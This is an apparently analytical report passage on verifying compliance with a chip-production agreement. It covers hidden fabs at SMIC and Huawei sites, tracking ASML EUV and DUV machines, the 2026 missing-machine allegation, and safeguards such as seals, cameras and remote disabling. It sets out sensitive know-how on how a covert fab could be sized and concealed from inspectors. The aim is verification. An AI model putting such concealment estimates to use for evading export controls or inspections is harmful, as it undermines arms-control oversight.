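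*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings connected by a bridge. An automated track carries wafers across it, so for production the buildings form one cleanroom. The US government has put one building on its export blacklist because of its work on advanced chips. The other is allowed to import many machines because it officially runs only older processes. A satellite image can show the bridge, but only someone inside the factory or with access to its records can tell which wafers cross it.

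### A small line inside an existing site

A hidden production line inside an existing factory would be even harder to spot, because chipmakers routinely put new machines into buildings they already have. NIST's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* covers American subsidies for modernising and expanding fabs within their existing footprints. Intel planned to install new equipment in its existing Fab 42 in Arizona, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Intel Ocotillo* (2024).

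A hidden line starting 2,200 wafers a month in a legacy fab that starts 50,000 would add about 4% to the fab's output. It would add perhaps 10% to the fab's electricity use if each hidden wafer needed more than twice as much electricity as a legacy wafer. Ordinary swings in demand could easily cause changes of that size, so satellites and air samples would reveal practically nothing.

A display factory would be almost as good a host, although its owner would have to explain why it was receiving lithography machines for wafers. Other kinds of plant would conceal a fab less well than an electronics factory. An aluminium smelter, for example, draws hundreds of megawatts and emits plenty of CF4, which would hide the fab's share of both, but it is dusty, shakes the ground and has no use for ultrapure water or photoresist.

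Refitting a building can still change how it looks from outside. Recent satellite images of Pingtong, a Chinese site that experts believe makes plutonium cores for warheads, show new vents and heat-dispersion features on an old building, according to Hindustan Times' *Satellite images from China show expansion of secret nuclear weapons facilities*. Analysts noticed because they were already watching Pingtong closely. New vents on a legacy fab would attract no attention, so inspectors would have to rely on site access, informants, or the plant's purchases of gases and chemicals.

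### Huawei's undisclosed plants

The nearest thing to a real test is the network of fabs that Huawei allegedly runs under other companies' names. The United States began restricting sales to Huawei in 2019, which gave the company a reason to buy machines through firms that were not blacklisted.

In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, told Bloomberg that Huawei was secretly building up its own chip production. According to Mobile World Live, the association claimed that Huawei had at least two existing factories, at least three more under construction, and an estimated $30 billion from the governments in Beijing and Shenzhen. TRT World's *China's Huawei building 'secret network for chips', trade group claims* says Huawei had moved into chip production only the year before. The association's members include ASML, which sells machines to Chinese fabs, and TSMC,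 Samsung and Intel, which compete with them. The association was therefore well placed to hear about unfamiliar buyers, but also had commercial interests at stake. The US Commerce Department said it was not surprised and was watching the situation.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala added maps in October 2024. They assembled an incomplete family tree of companies and checked some of the addresses against satellite images. PengXinWei, a blacklisted maker of advanced chips, had a new neighbour across the street, a start-up called Pengjin High-Tech that was free to import nearly all Western equipment. Another firm, Pensun, was building next to SMIC. The images show that the plants are close together, but not that machines move between them, which is a sensible inference.

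In May 2025 the Financial Times identified three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. It relied on several people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*. The newspaper compared images from 2022 with ones from April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. One plant was Huawei's own. The others nominally belonged to the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure, whose buildings had gone up since 2022, as TrendForce reports. Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on whether the main plant was working. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes it as already in operation, while OODA Loop's article describes Huawei as still building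 a production line.

Later that month, Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, relayed a longer list from Korean media of at least 11 fabs under seven companies in Shenzhen, Dongguan, Qingdao and Fujian. Most of the companies belong to local governments, and none publicly acknowledges a link to Huawei. The list rested mainly on talk among industry insiders and factory staff, plus a satellite analysis by the Korean outlet The Elec. The figures are shaky. The article attributes nine production fabs to three of the companies and three more to SwaySure, which already makes twelve. It also says that five sites can make chips finer than 7 nm, which is hard to reconcile with SMIC being the only Chinese company mass-producing 7 nm chips.

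In July 2026, Li reported in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were planning a memory fab in Shenzhen. Huawei denies that it runs a network of 11 fabs, according to *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026).

At Guanlan, the first public warning came about a year after construction began, and an illustrated description of the three sites came about two years after that. Both times, the lead came from people, and images helped confirm the location, size and dates. People who knew of the project also revealed the prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Governments may have known before the press.

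Taking three years to expose an undeclared fab could be too slow. A plant that took two years to build and then ran for one year at its full output of 2,200 wafers per month would have made about 250,000 H100-equivalents by then.

Guanlan is also an easy case. Huawei needed to hide its ownership of the plants from export officials, whereas a state that broke an arms-control agreement would try to hide what the building was for. Huawei put up large buildings in a distinctive style in the suburbs of a major city. The known cases are only the ones that somebody discovered, so they cannot show how many plants a better-disguised programme could keep secret.

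### The comparison with secret nuclear plants

States have gone to greater lengths to hide nuclear plants. Iran began building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000 and put its main halls underground. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, and independent analysts then found it in commercial satellite images. Iran built a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, two or three years after construction began, and their intelligence agencies had been following it for some time. As at Guanlan, human sources or intelligence came first and public images followed. Natanz also shows that a state can bury a plant of the necessary size, because its underground halls are several times larger than the cleanroom of a 2,200 wpm fab.

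A suspicious nuclear building is easier to interpret than a suspected fab. China's Pingtong site has a ventilation stack 360 feet high, and its layout resembles that of plants in other countries that make plutonium cores. Few civilian buildings look like that. Enrichment plants are less distinctive, but the world has few of them and a state must declare each one, so finding an undeclared plant comes close to proving a violation. China has dozens of legal chip fabs and many more display and solar factories, so finding another such building proves nothing until someone establishes what it makes.

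Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can tell from the isotopes in a few microscopic uranium particles whether a plant has enriched uranium and how far. Chip production leaves no such trace, since the NF3 released in making AI chips is the same molecule as the NF3 released in making television screens.

In some ways, a fab is harder to keep secret than a uranium enrichment plant. Iran's plant at Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which could have produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb in roughly a year, and even one bomb is significant. A small fab has to run for years to produce a significant number of chips, and throughout that time it needs regular deliveries of chemicals and spare parts, and engineers who can maintain the machines.

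## Keeping track of EUV machines

EUV machines need more outside help than most machines in a fab. ASML builds, transports and installs every one, and sends engineers to maintain it for as long as it runs, so the company should know where each machine is. This makes EUV machines easier to count than chips or wafers. But the count has to be complete, because one missing machine could expose enough wafers for the hidden fab in the example. The count became the subject of an international dispute in 2026, when the US government told ASML it feared that one of the machines had reached China.

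### How an EUV machine works

EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, is hard to produce. In the machine's light source, a laser fires two pulses at a fast-moving drop of tin, vaporising it and producing EUV light. According to ASML, this happens up to 50,000 times a second. The laser is so bulky that it normally stands on the floor below the rest of the machine, so the building needs room for it there.

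Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors instead of passing through the lenses that older machines use. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at most about 70% of the light. The beam typically reflects eleven times, which leaves only about 2% of the light (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). One of these reflections is off the photomask, and the mirrors after it shrink the mask's pattern by a factor of four before it reaches the wafer. A moving stage positions the wafer to within a few nanometres.

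Tin from the light source gradually settles on the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to clean or replace the mirror regularly. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. Anyone running a stolen machine would have to make these parts or find a secret supply of them.

ASML also argues that nobody could move an EUV machine unnoticed, let alone run one, because it is about as big as a school bus and weighs some 180 tonnes (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). An article reposted on SoylentNews adds that a machine has 100,000 components and travels on several planes. Once the machine is inside a building, however, its size does little to reveal it. It uses somewhat more than 1 MW, a few per cent of the 20 to 40 MW that the whole hidden plant would use.

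The claim that nobody could run an EUV machine without ASML's help is plausible but harder to verify. Former ASML engineers reportedly built China's prototype EUV machine, so China has people who understand the technology. A shortage of spare parts would probably stop them sooner than a lack of knowledge. A stolen machine might work badly and soon fail, but ASML has not published how long one can run without its help.

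### Counting 340 machines

ASML says it has made 340 EUV machines, of which 314 are in operation and 26 are decommissioned. Outsiders can roughly check the total against the company's annual reports, which show about 300 EUV sales from 2018 to 2025. That leaves about 40 for the first months of 2026 and the years before 2018, when ASML sold only a few machines a year, which is plausible.

ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and plans to ship more than 60 in 2026, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments to meet memory demand surge*. At that rate, inspectors would have to register only a little over one new machine a week.

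Inspectors need to account for every EUV machine, because even a register that is 99.7% complete could miss one capable of handling all of the hidden fab's EUV exposures. A recent machine exposes about 160 wafers an hour, so running half the time it would make about 58,000 exposures a month. TSMC's 5 nm process, a close relative of the one used for the H100, reportedly uses EUV for about 14 layers, so one machine could handle about 4,200 wafer starts per month (wpm). That is nearly twice the hidden fab's 2,200 wpm. With TSMC's skill and a 70% yield, 4,200 wpm would produce about 4.4 million H100s in two years. A Chinese team working without ASML would do much worse, and would also need all the other machines and materials.

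A register also has to say what state each machine is in, because the evidence differs from one state to the next.

| State of the machine | What ASML's records could show | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| In operation | Data connection, service visits, orders for parts | A visit to confirm identity and location |
| In transit or being installed | Freight papers, installation team's reports | Seals on the crates and a check on arrival |
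| Idle or in storage | Last connection, storage address | Regular visits, or a camera |
| Moved to another fab | Work orders for the move | Notice beforehand, and checks at both ends |
| Decommissioned | Date, and where the machine went | The machine itself, or proof of destruction |
| Dismantled for parts | Serial numbers of the main modules | A separate account for each critical module |

ASML publishes two categories, in operation and decommissioned, and neither clearly covers machines on their way to a customer. Assuming shipping and installation take six months, about 24 machines would have been in transit or being installed at any time in 2025. ASML may count them as operating or may not yet include them in the 340. An agreement would have to settle such definitions first, because machines that fit no category would be the easiest to lose track of.

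### The 2026 allegation

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised the matter with ASML's leaders in several meetings, including one in April 2026. After the April meeting, ASML wrote a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and began circulating it in Washington. The company has never had permission to sell EUV machines to China. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked the first sale at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

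Bloomberg obtained the document and published the story in June, and Hindustan Times carried it as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*. The document gives the figures of 314 and 26 machines and places none of them in China. ASML also claims in the document that it can automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connection, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help.

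In a second accusation, senior US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, and components that could be used in them. They refused to show this evidence because it was too sensitive, and they would not say whether they had seen any sign of an actual machine. They also claimed that ASML was giving technical support to SwaySure, the memory maker whose plant stands beside Huawei's in Guanlan. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

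ASML denied both accusations. It told Reuters that it had sent China no EUV machines, and no parts or other equipment "specially designed" for them, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026).

In July, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the authorities saw no reason for enforcement action at that time, according to *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (2026). He would not say whether the Americans had shared any information. A week earlier, on 3 July, civil servants at the Dutch foreign ministry had described the Bloomberg article as sharing "rumours" in the memo *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026). Sjoerdsma had met Lutnick in Washington on 23 June, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, though his stated purpose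 was to argue against new export controls.

The most detailed later account is an Economist article from July, which Hindustan Times republished as *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. It reports that ASML had asked for evidence several times and received none. Some people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some believed related components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected the real issue was ASML's mostly legal sales of older DUV machines and parts.

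Nobody appears to have published evidence since then. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, a commentary reposted by МирТесен, also notes that none had appeared. The political debate is now about the MATCH Act, an American bill that would stop ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China and from servicing those already there. Its supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, and Congress will probably vote in mid-December, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). On 3 December, Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported that the Dutch parliament was writing to Congress to oppose export restrictions on companies such as ASML. The bill's recent momentum comes more from a scandal at Nvidia than from the missing-machine claim, according to *Not all America's new chip curbs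 on China are well-advised*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times.

Based on the public evidence, it seems very unlikely that a complete ASML EUV machine is in China. The US government could punish ASML but has not, which suggests that its evidence is weak, although officials might also be holding back to protect a source. The claim about parts is more plausible, and ASML's count of its machines does little to confirm or rule it out.

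### What ASML's records prove

ASML's records are most convincing for the 314 machines in operation. Each one probably cost well over $100 million, and the owners are a handful of companies, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, that want to use their machines around the clock, so they would notice a theft. Under an arms-control agreement, though, the owner itself might be cheating, either on its own initiative or on its government's orders. ASML could then provide valuable evidence, because it has its own connection to the machine and its own engineers on site.

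The connection shows that a machine is communicating, but not necessarily where it is. A lost connection may also have an innocent cause. If each of the 314 machines lost its connection twice a year for ordinary reasons, ASML would have about 12 alarms a week to explain. An owner could try to feed ASML false data while running the machine for another purpose, but this would be difficult to keep up because the data would have to match the wear that engineers find on the parts.

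None of this helps track the 26 decommissioned machines (8% of the total), because a machine that no longer runs is not expected to send data. ASML says it knows where they are, but it has not published what happened to each one. Most are probably early models, which expose wafers slowly, but their mirrors, stages and light sources could still be useful to a state trying to build its own machine. Reuters reported in 2025 that second-hand parts from older ASML machines had helped China build its prototype.

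The two sides' statements are also easiest to reconcile on parts. The officials spoke of components that *could* be used in EUV systems, and ASML denied shipping any *specially designed* for them. Both statements would be true if ASML had shipped pumps or sensors that fit both DUV and EUV machines. In *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, Jacobs describes the components as "for use with EUV systems", a stronger accusation than the one Bloomberg reported. ASML's statement also covers only its own shipments, so it would still be true if a mirror reached China through a supplier, or through a dealer who salvaged it from a scrapped machine.

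The alleged transport equipment is harder to explain, because a country with no EUV machines would have little reason to import a frame for moving one. ASML denies having shipped the equipment. The frame might have other uses, or the officials might have misidentified it. Outsiders cannot tell without a shipping record or a photograph.

ASML has a strong reason to keep accurate records, because it could lose its export licences over an illegal sale, but it also has a strong reason not to discover a problem. It built the machines, keeps the list, operates the alarm and wrote the paper defending itself. The accusers have interests too, since the US government wants ASML to sell less to China. An agreement should not have to depend on either side's claims.

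### What would settle the question

Bloomberg wrote that ASML was trying to prove a negative, which is more feasible for whole machines than it sounds. ASML made every commercial EUV machine, so if inspectors found all 340 outside China, they would have shown that none was in China without entering the country.

Inspectors would first need a complete list of serial numbers. They should not rely on ASML alone, because if it left a machine off the list, they would not know to look for it. Zeiss knows how many sets of mirrors it has delivered, and Trumpf knows how many lasers. Both totals, minus spares, should match ASML's production records. ASML would need the help of both suppliers to hide a machine from the start.

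The inspectors would then have to see the machines themselves. Checking a random sample would not be enough. If m of N machines are missing and inspectors look for n of them, the chance that they discover at least one gap is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

If ten of the 314 operating machines were missing, checking 65 at random would give inspectors a 90% chance of discovering the diversion. If only one were missing, they would have to check 283 for the same chance. Since one machine is enough for a significant fab, they might as well visit all of them. This is manageable because the machines are in a few dozen buildings at most, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Europe. The visits would have to take place within a short period, and no machines could be moved during that time, or an owner could show the same machine twice.

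A serial number on a metal plate is easy to copy, so inspectors would need a better way to identify a machine. Every set of mirrors has tiny errors in its shape, which engineers measure to correct the image. The pattern of these errors could serve as a fingerprint, although it changes as parts age, and nobody seems to have tested the idea for verification.

Inspectors would need to see each decommissioned machine or convincing remains of it. A certificate from a scrap dealer would not be enough. The mirrors deserve the most attention, because they are small, durable and very hard to make.

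Inspectors could not account for every part, because the 340 machines contain 34 million components, or 100,000 each, most of them ordinary. They could track perhaps a few dozen critical modules in each machine, including the mirrors, the laser, the tin-drop generator and the stages, and require ASML to return or destroy each one it replaces. Dual-use parts would still go uncounted.

To settle the American allegation about parts, an inspector would need a specific detail from the US government, such as a serial number, a shipping date or the name of a recipient. Dutch customs could then compare it with export declarations and ASML's stock records. If the source is too sensitive to reveal publicly, the US government could show it to a small group of cleared inspectors. Without such a lead, neither ASML nor the Dutch authorities know which of many thousands of shipments to check.

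Even a perfect inventory would cover only the machines that ASML made. If China finished an EUV machine of its own, the inventory would miss it.

### Safeguards for the machines

A one-time inventory of EUV machines goes out of date with the next delivery. Inspectors could keep it current with a registry, seals, cameras, checks at ASML's factory gate and a way to disable machines remotely. Arms-control inspectors have long experience with all of these except remote disabling, for which the evidence comes mostly from industry.

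**Registry.** To control equipment transfers, the executive council in MIRI's draft agreement would almost certainly need a list of the equipment. ASML evidently already has one for EUV machines. The United States and Russia kept a shared list of nuclear weapons under the New START treaty. Each missile had a unique identifier, and the two countries exchanged a full database twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Inspectors could check a missile against its entry. A registry like this can fail if a country stops reporting, as Russia did in 2023 while keeping its missiles.

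**Seals.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses thousands of seals on nuclear material and equipment. A seal reveals that someone has opened a container, but does not stop them from opening it. On an EUV machine, inspectors could seal the joints between the heaviest sections, or the fixings that hold the machine to the floor, because nobody needs to undo these unless they are moving the machine. Inspectors could not seal the maintenance panels, because engineers open them constantly. An idle machine, or a crate of spare mirrors, would be simpler to seal.

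**Cameras.** The IAEA also runs tamper-resistant cameras in nuclear plants, and some send their images to its headquarters. Chipmakers would object to cameras in their cleanrooms because the pictures might reveal which machines process which layers. An inspectorate could point a camera only at the base of the EUV machine, or at the few doors large enough for its sections to pass through. Removing a machine takes many days, so one picture an hour would be enough.

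**Portal monitoring.** Inspectors can also stay at the factory gate and count what leaves. From 1988, under a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans installed an X-ray machine large enough for railway wagons because a permitted missile looked like a banned one.

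ASML assembles its EUV machines at Veldhoven in the Netherlands, so inspectors at one gate could monitor almost all the world's production. At 60 machines a year, the workload would be light. It would be harder to identify EUV modules among the site's other shipments without learning too much about ASML's designs. Each EUV machine leaves in many crates, and ASML also shipped 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025 and regularly ships spare parts. Parts that suppliers send directly to a customer or a repair centre would not pass through the gate.

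**Remote disabling.** In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut down EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML has never demonstrated this publicly, but remote locking has worked on other machinery. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. CNN reported that someone locked the machines remotely after they reached Chechnya. The thieves were reportedly looking for a way around the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts.

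A thief who expects a shutdown command will disconnect the machine. A safer design would make the machine stop unless it received a new digital code regularly, for example every month. Engineers with long physical access might eventually replace the control software, but they would risk breaking a machine they could not easily repair.

The main objection to such a lock is political. Whoever issues the codes could stop most of the world's advanced chip production, and so could a hacker who stole them. Taiwan and South Korea would be reluctant to give anyone that power. The parties could require two separate organisations to approve a shutdown, or they could let machines run for several months after the last code to leave time to correct a mistake. A longer grace period, however, would give a cheater more time to use a diverted machine.

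Refusing to service a diverted machine is a cruder way to disable it, but ASML could do this now. It works only if the owner cannot find parts and engineers elsewhere, and it cuts off much of the supplier's information about the machine. The MATCH Act would bring about a version of this refusal for older equipment. A lithography specialist quoted in the Economist's December article expects that if ASML stopped servicing its DUV machines in China, a Chinese company would probably take them over, hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

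## DUV machines and chips made without EUV

An inventory of ASML's 340 EUV machines would not account for any chip SMIC has made, because SMIC has no EUV machine, as far as anyone has shown. It uses immersion DUV machines, which ASML has sold legally to China for years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain, but the only lithography machines they list as an input to monitor are EUV machines. That leaves a large gap, because a hidden line producing 2,200 wafers per month would need only one to three immersion machines, and China has imported about 340 of them.

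### Printing a 28 nm pitch with 193 nm light

The smallest half-pitch a single exposure can print is k₁ × λ / NA, where k₁ is the process factor, λ is the wavelength, and NA is the numerical aperture of the lens. For an immersion machine, even the lowest possible k₁ of 0.25 gives a full pitch of about 71 nm. The finest wires in TSMC's 5 nm process have a pitch of 28 nm, which is too fine for an immersion machine to print in a single exposure.

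Self-aligned quadruple patterning closes this gap. The lithography machine prints lines at four times the final pitch, in this case 112 nm. A deposition machine coats the lines with an even film, and an etching machine removes the film from all the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line. Another etch removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, at a pitch of 56 nm. The fab then repeats the deposition and etching steps with the walls as the starting lines to reach 28 nm.

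The lithography machine therefore only has to print a half-pitch of 56 nm, which requires

k₁ = 56 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.39

A machine that can work at 0.27 can easily achieve this value. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* applies the same calculation to even older machines.

| Process with these wires | Wire pitch | Machine | Printed pitch | k₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm | 28 nm | Immersion, 193 nm light, NA 1.35 | 112 nm | 0.39 |
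| TSMC 7 nm | 40 nm | Dry, 193 nm light, NA 0.93 | 160 nm | 0.39 |
| TSMC 16 nm | 64 nm | Dry, 248 nm light, NA 0.80 | 256 nm | 0.41 |

The second row matters for an agreement because a machine without water under its lens can, in theory, print the wires of a 7 nm chip. Nobody is known to have mass-produced 7 nm chips that way, and SemiAnalysis expects it to cost more than using immersion machines.

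### What the extra steps cost

If resolution were the only limit, quadruple patterning could reach a pitch below 20 nm. In practice, alignment and defects stop chipmakers much earlier.

The film produces long parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that start and stop, so the fab must cut the lines with further exposures. At a 28 nm pitch, each wire and each gap is about 14 nm wide. A cut that removes one wire without damaging its neighbours must have its edges inside the gaps on either side, which leaves a margin of 7 nm in each direction. ASML's NXT:1980i, the most common immersion machine in China, aligns a layer to within 2.5 nm of one printed on another machine of the same type. That error takes up more than a third of the margin, and any error in the size of the cut or the thickness of the film reduces it further. At a 40 nm pitch the margin is 10 nm, which is one reason 7 nm chips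 are much easier to make this way than 5 nm ones.

In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the thickness of a film sets the spacing, and only the cuts need aligning. SemiAnalysis describes quadruple patterning as the alignment of four lithography layers, but that description fits a different method, where a fab divides one layer among four separate exposures.

Every added step also takes machine time and creates another chance of a defect. Fedasiuk and Torres, in their paper for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), write that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. They estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. (A scanner is a lithography machine that sweeps the image across the wafer.)

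Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, calculated that making a 5 nm wafer without EUV would raise its lithography cost by 55% to 60%. Lithography is about 30% of the wafer's total cost, so the wafer would cost a little under 20% more. The AEI paper cites a higher estimate of 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%.

Yield affects the cost of a working chip much more than the higher wafer cost does. If a wafer costs 20% more and the yield falls from 80% to 40%, each good die costs 2.4 times as much. That is a serious handicap for a company competing with TSMC, but it would matter little to a cheating government, because the processor die is only a small part of the price of a finished accelerator.

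### What SMIC has made this way

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, when TechInsights found one in a bitcoin-mining machine. In 2023 the company used an improved process called N+2 to make the Kirin 9000S, the main processor of a new Huawei phone. Patel and colleagues consider N+2 a true 7 nm process, comparable in density to TSMC's 7 nm process from 2018.

N+3 is the newest SMIC process that a published teardown has clearly confirmed. TechInsights identified it in December 2025 in another Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, and found it denser than N+2 but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* says that SMIC has produced chips with a smaller gate pitch than Intel's current 18A process. Even if that is right, the distance between gates is only one of several dimensions that determine density, and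 doubling is enough to print gates 50 nm apart.

SMIC may not get much further with its present machines. In an Economist article on chip curbs that Hindustan Times republished this month, Bernstein analyst David Dai says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with these machines. McGuire (2025) also told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that China could not make anything better than 7 nm at scale. N+3 does not contradict him, since a chip in one phone model is little evidence of volume or yield.

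The best recent evidence on yield comes from the same Economist article, in which industry insiders estimate about 40% for advanced chips made with DUV machines, compared with the usual 80%. The article does not give a die size, but the 40% figure agrees with an older rumour. In 2023, Patel and colleagues heard from Chinese sources that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, twice as many as TSMC's comparable processes. If defects are randomly scattered, that density would give a yield of 39% on a 665 mm² Ascend die and over 80% on a phone chip.

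This agreement could be a coincidence, and neither figure comes from SMIC's own records. If 40% is right for Ascend dies, the hidden fab in the example would need about 1,600 wpm instead of the 2,200 based on Morgan Stanley's 30%. The difference is too small to change the conclusions about machines, so the larger figure can still be used.

SMIC's lithography machines are probably not the reason its yields are low. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC used the original NXT:1980i to produce more than 100,000 wafers of 7 nm chips a month at very high yield. A state with the same machines and better engineers could therefore achieve considerably higher yields than SMIC has.

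### How many machines a hidden line needs

Each wafer has to pass through an immersion machine many times. The number of wafers that one machine can support is

wpm per machine = passes per hour × share of time in use × 730 / passes per wafer

where 730 is the number of hours in an average month. The AEI paper gives a speed of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the machines China has been buying. At 275 an hour, with the machine in use 80% of the time and 50 immersion passes per wafer, one machine supports about 3,200 wpm. The 80% is an assumption, which leaves nearly five hours a day for maintenance and waiting. The 50 passes lie between the 40 critical layers and the 60 layers in total that Patel and colleagues attribute to N+2.

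A fab might not reach these speeds. Patel and colleagues assume 165 passes an hour, because ASML's advertised speed depends on a short exposure and SMIC has older versions of the machine. The table shows what one machine could support at that speed, and how many machines a line of 2,200 wpm would need.

| Immersion passes per wafer | At 275 passes an hour | At 165 passes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,200 wpm (1 machine) | 1,900 wpm (2 machines) |
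| 80 | 2,000 wpm (2 machines) | 1,200 wpm (2 machines) |
| 120 | 1,300 wpm (2 machines) | 800 wpm (3 machines) |

An operator would probably want a spare machine, since a line with one machine stops whenever that machine breaks down. A small line has one technical advantage, because printing every layer on the same machine avoids mismatch between machines.

Other estimates support a number this low. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's first 7 nm fab to make 30,000 wpm with 15 immersion machines, or 2,000 each. Their figures assume no downtime, and at 80% use each machine would process 1,600. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, more cautiously estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 chips of the Ascend 910C class a year, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), a Russian news report. At two dies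 per chip and a 30% yield, that is about 700 wpm. At that rate, three or four machines would still be enough to make 500,000 H100-equivalents in two years.

The same formula gives an upper limit on what China's declared fabs could produce, but it is too high to be useful. About 300 of China's immersion machines are NXT:1980i or better. At 2,000 wpm each, they could support 600,000 wpm of 7 nm production, at least ten times most estimates of what China makes. Most of these machines print memory and legacy chips, so inspectors who know only how many machines there are cannot tell whether three of them have been switched to 7 nm production.

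### The fleet in China

CTS has published the most detailed public count. It estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 are NXT:1980i machines, 28 are more advanced, and about 45 are older. CTS wants the United States and its allies to ban all immersion sales to China, so it has a reason to emphasise how many machines China has. Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but doubts some of the other estimates, and notes that nobody knows how many machines are running.

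More than half of the fleet is new. China bought 15 to 20 immersion machines a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. It then bought about 90 in 2024 and, by CTS's count, 89 in 2025. The 2024 figure comes from the AEI paper, which found that Chinese buyers took 70% of the 129 immersion DUV machines ASML sold that year. The 70% is well known in Washington, but the people who quote it are not independent sources for it. McGuire, for example, takes it from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. ASML's published accounts do not break down immersion sales by country, but they show that China provided 41% of its revenue from new machines in 2024.

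ASML's machines commonly stay in use for decades, so waiting for them to wear out will not solve the problem. Machines from 2024 and 2025 could outlast an agreement signed today.

CTS's total also omits machines that an inspectorate would care about. It excludes dry DUV machines and the fabs that foreign companies run in China. It also covers only imports from ASML, although Chinese production lines use Nikon machines too, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* The number of dry DUV machines in China is unclear. In 2023 ASML's head in China put the number of the company's DUV and metrology machines there at about 1,400, but he did not say how many were scanners rather than metrology machines, which only measure wafers. Press figures can also be wrong. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) came from a mistranslation,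 and 600 was ASML's target for yearly production worldwide.

### Resale, upgrades and servicing

Buyers can get DUV machines second-hand instead of from ASML. The 1980Di, an early version of the NXT:1980i, is readily available used, according to Tom's Hardware. A dealer in a third country could sell one to a front company, and ASML might learn of the sale only if the new owner asked it for help.

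Owners can also improve a machine after delivery. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and engineers from outside ASML, well enough to sustain 7 nm production, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The US government had tried to prevent some of this a year earlier with a rule on software that adapts DUV machines for multipatterning. Because of such upgrades, a register of model names alone would soon be misleading, and inspectors would need to measure how fast each machine runs and how accurately it aligns.

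DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. McGuire told Congress that staff from ASML and other allied toolmakers were still working inside advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. The upgrades reported by the Financial Times suggest he may be too confident, because engineers who can improve a scanner can presumably maintain one. But those engineers have worked with ASML staff and spare parts available in the country, and nobody has tested how they would manage without them.

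Dependence on ASML for parts and service is a weaker safeguard against a hidden line than against the whole Chinese industry. The line's operator could never let ASML's engineers in, but would have only a few machines to maintain. The operator could buy several second-hand machines for parts or order parts through a declared fab. Parts for three extra machines would add about 1% to what the Chinese fleet uses, too little for ASML to notice.

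### The dispute over sales and servicing

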